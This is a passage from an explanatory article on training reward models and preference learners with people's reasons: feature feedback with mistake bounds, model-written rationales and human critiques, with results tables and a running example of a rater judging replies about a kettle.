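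The original guarantee doesn't cover such errors. Sabato (2023), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, extended it to allow up to $k$ exceptions, meaning rounds in which the person gives a wrong answer, a wrong feature or both. An earlier version from 2020 also tolerated exceptions, but its limit grew with the square of $k$. Sabato's algorithm deletes any rule that collects $m$ conditions, because a correct rule never needs that many. It makes at most

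$$m(m-1)+mk$$

mistakes. For the kettle rater this is $12+4k$, so ten exceptions raise the limit from 12 to 52. If every group has a different correct answer, another algorithm makes at most $2m(m-1)+6k$ mistakes on average, so the cost of an exception no longer grows with the number of groups. That version doesn't suit the kettle rater, whose two reasons for rejection lead to the same verdict.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups. They allowed any set of possible teachers, where a teacher is a rule for giving the right answers and a rule for choosing which feature to name. For each set they defined a number $d$ and proved that the best possible program makes at most $d$ mistakes. If a rater rejects replies for any of $R$ combinations, each with at most $M$ features, and accepts everything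 else, $d$ is at most $RM$. The kettle rater has two combinations of at most two features, so the best program makes at most four mistakes.

Features can be much more informative than verdicts. In one example, the right answer depends on a single feature out of an infinite list. A program given only the right answers can keep making mistakes forever if the examples are unfavourable, but a program also given the feature makes only one mistake, because the person's first correction reveals the rule.

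Wrong features can also be expensive. With up to $k$ exceptions, a simple strategy makes at most

$$(k+1)d+k$$

mistakes. It runs the best program for a perfect teacher and starts again whenever that program has made $d+1$ mistakes, since at least one correction must then have been wrong. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that no strategy can do much better for every set of teachers. They constructed teachers whose features reveal nothing until the program has collected $d$ of them, much as a bank might split the code to a vault among several employees. Many real teachers should be easier to learn from, and Sabato's result shows that this is true of teachers who fit the group model. These proofs limit the damage from wrong features, but they can't predict how often raters will name them.

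### Explanations written by models

The third method uses explanations in ordinary language, written by people or generated by a model. A model's explanation is only a guess at someone else's reasons.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models write an explanation, or rationale, for each recorded preference. They then trained a language model on both the preferences and the rationales:

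$$L=L_{\text{preference}}-\gamma\log \pi(\text{rationale}\mid \text{request, both replies, which one won})$$

The second term rewards the model for assigning a high probability $\pi$ to the rationale, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. On one dataset, a model trained without rationales needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat its starting version 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while 3,000 were enough with rationales. The model trained with rationales also wrote replies that were more than 80% shorter on average. General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity, worked faster than detailed ones about the particular replies, perhaps because the same qualities recur in many comparisons.

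Just and colleagues also trained models on bad rationales. A model trained on shuffled rationales, each attached to the wrong comparison, won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. The researchers didn't compare either model with one trained on preferences alone, but losses this large suggest that bad rationales are much worse than none. However, raters' false reasons are more likely to be plausible than irrelevant or reversed, and this experiment doesn't show how much damage plausible false reasons do.

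Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had GPT-4o guess which qualities had led to each preference, from a list of 25 in five categories. They used the guesses to stop a model from drifting towards a few dominant qualities as it trained on its own replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the method beat an established one by about two percentage points. The guesses seem to have helped, but nobody asked the annotators whether the guesses matched their actual reasons.

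### Critiques written by people

Early results from training on human explanations were discouraging. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained some reward models to write a justification before choosing between two replies. These models scored 90.0 or lower on RewardBench and generally did worse than models trained only on ratings or choices. According to the paper, a likely reason is that a model can infer why one reply is better more effectively on its own than by relying on people's explanations.

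Newer work rewards a model for good critiques instead of having it imitate human ones. The model writes several critiques of the same two replies, each ending in a verdict, and training favours the attempts that earn the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a model can earn it with a bad critique, because it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3-Preference. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with critiques that didn't match the human ones.

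The model therefore received an extra reward if its verdict was correct and its main arguments overlapped enough with the human critique. This reportedly raised the average score on seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven individual scores with the reward average 63.4%, so the true gain was probably 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

Most datasets contain few human critiques. Using them where they exist and rewarding only correct verdicts elsewhere did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. Wang and colleagues got better results by training a second model to estimate the extra reward for comparisons without a human critique.

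An incomplete human critique can also penalise a better one from the model. The measure of overlap is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's arguments that match ($P$) with the share of the human's arguments that the model covers ($R$). Suppose the kettle rater mentions only the deadline, while the model mentions the deadline, the apology and the sales offer. Then $P=1/3$, $R=1$ and

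$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=0.5$$

The extra reward requires a score above 0.5, so the more complete critique earns no more than a false one. Treating the two alike is a weaker form of assuming that unmentioned features are irrelevant. The human justifications average 215 characters, so many are probably incomplete.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same two small language models. Their training data contained 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The scores are averages over seven tests of reward models.

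| Training method | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and agreement with human critiques | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

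Training the models to imitate the critiques made one slightly worse. It improved the other, but by less than rewarding correct verdicts did. Rewarding agreement with human critiques produced about the same scores as rewarding verdicts alone, with a fifth of the comparisons. The critiques may have made up for the missing data, or the other 48,000 comparisons may have done little to improve the scores.

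EnGRICH did about three points better than rewarding verdicts alone. It trains a helper model on human critiques to list what a good critique of a given pair of replies should cover. A second helper marks each item as covered, missing or wrong. The reward model earns extra credit for covering the items correctly and isn't penalized for raising others. In the kettle example, it would get full credit for mentioning the apology and the sales offer as well as the deadline.

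The gain depended on combining the critiques with verdicts. When Li and colleagues stopped training the first helper after it had learned from the human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7, slightly below the 67.4 for verdicts alone. When they gave the extra credit only for comparisons that had human critiques, the average was also 67.4. A much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the critiques into lists of points, so some of the improvement may reflect its judgement rather than the raters'.

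Even after training, reward models give reasons that differ substantially from people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured how consistent a model's reasons were with human ones. Training that rewarded both correct verdicts and consistent reasons raised this consistency from 25% to only 37%.

### What each method assumes about raters

| Use of the reason | Honesty | Completeness | Accuracy | If the reason is wrong |
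|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one feature | Needed for each answer | Not needed | Raters must know which value of the feature they prefer | The model gets one false label among many |
| Swapping unmentioned features | Essential | Essential, apart from features that wouldn't change any verdict | Essential | One answer can create dozens of false comparisons |
| Reason tags | Needed to learn why people choose | An unticked reason counts as "no" | Tags should reflect what mattered | The model learns to predict a false reason, which may affect its scores |
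| Distinguishing feature | Needed in most rounds | One feature at a time is enough | The feature must separate whole groups of replies | The program makes a limited number of extra mistakes |
| Human critique | Needed | Depends on whether the method penalises extra points | The fault must be real, but needn't have caused the verdict | The model may learn to criticise harmless features |
| Model-written rationale | Raters give no reasons | Depends on the model | The model has to guess well | The model learns a false explanation of a real preference |

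The kettle rater's false complaint about the order number caused the program that asked for distinguishing features to make two extra mistakes. Under the swapping method, the same complaint creates 127 new comparisons, but only 47 have the right label. In 48, the label is backwards, because the rater would reject the reply labelled better and accept the other. In the remaining 32, the rater would reject both replies.

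In all these methods, a dishonest reason has the same effect as a mistaken one, because the model can't distinguish them. Careless raters can do the most harm when their answers are used to generate more data. A developer who uses swaps should therefore limit how many comparisons one answer can produce, and give those comparisons less weight than ones a person judged.

A critique can be useful for training even if it doesn't explain the rater's verdict. If a rater points out a factual error, a model can learn to notice such errors, even if the rater rejected the reply for its tone. Better scores after training on critiques therefore don't show that raters reported their reasons accurately. For example, the kettle rater who mentioned missing order numbers doesn't care about them, but a model might still improve by learning to spot them because other people do.
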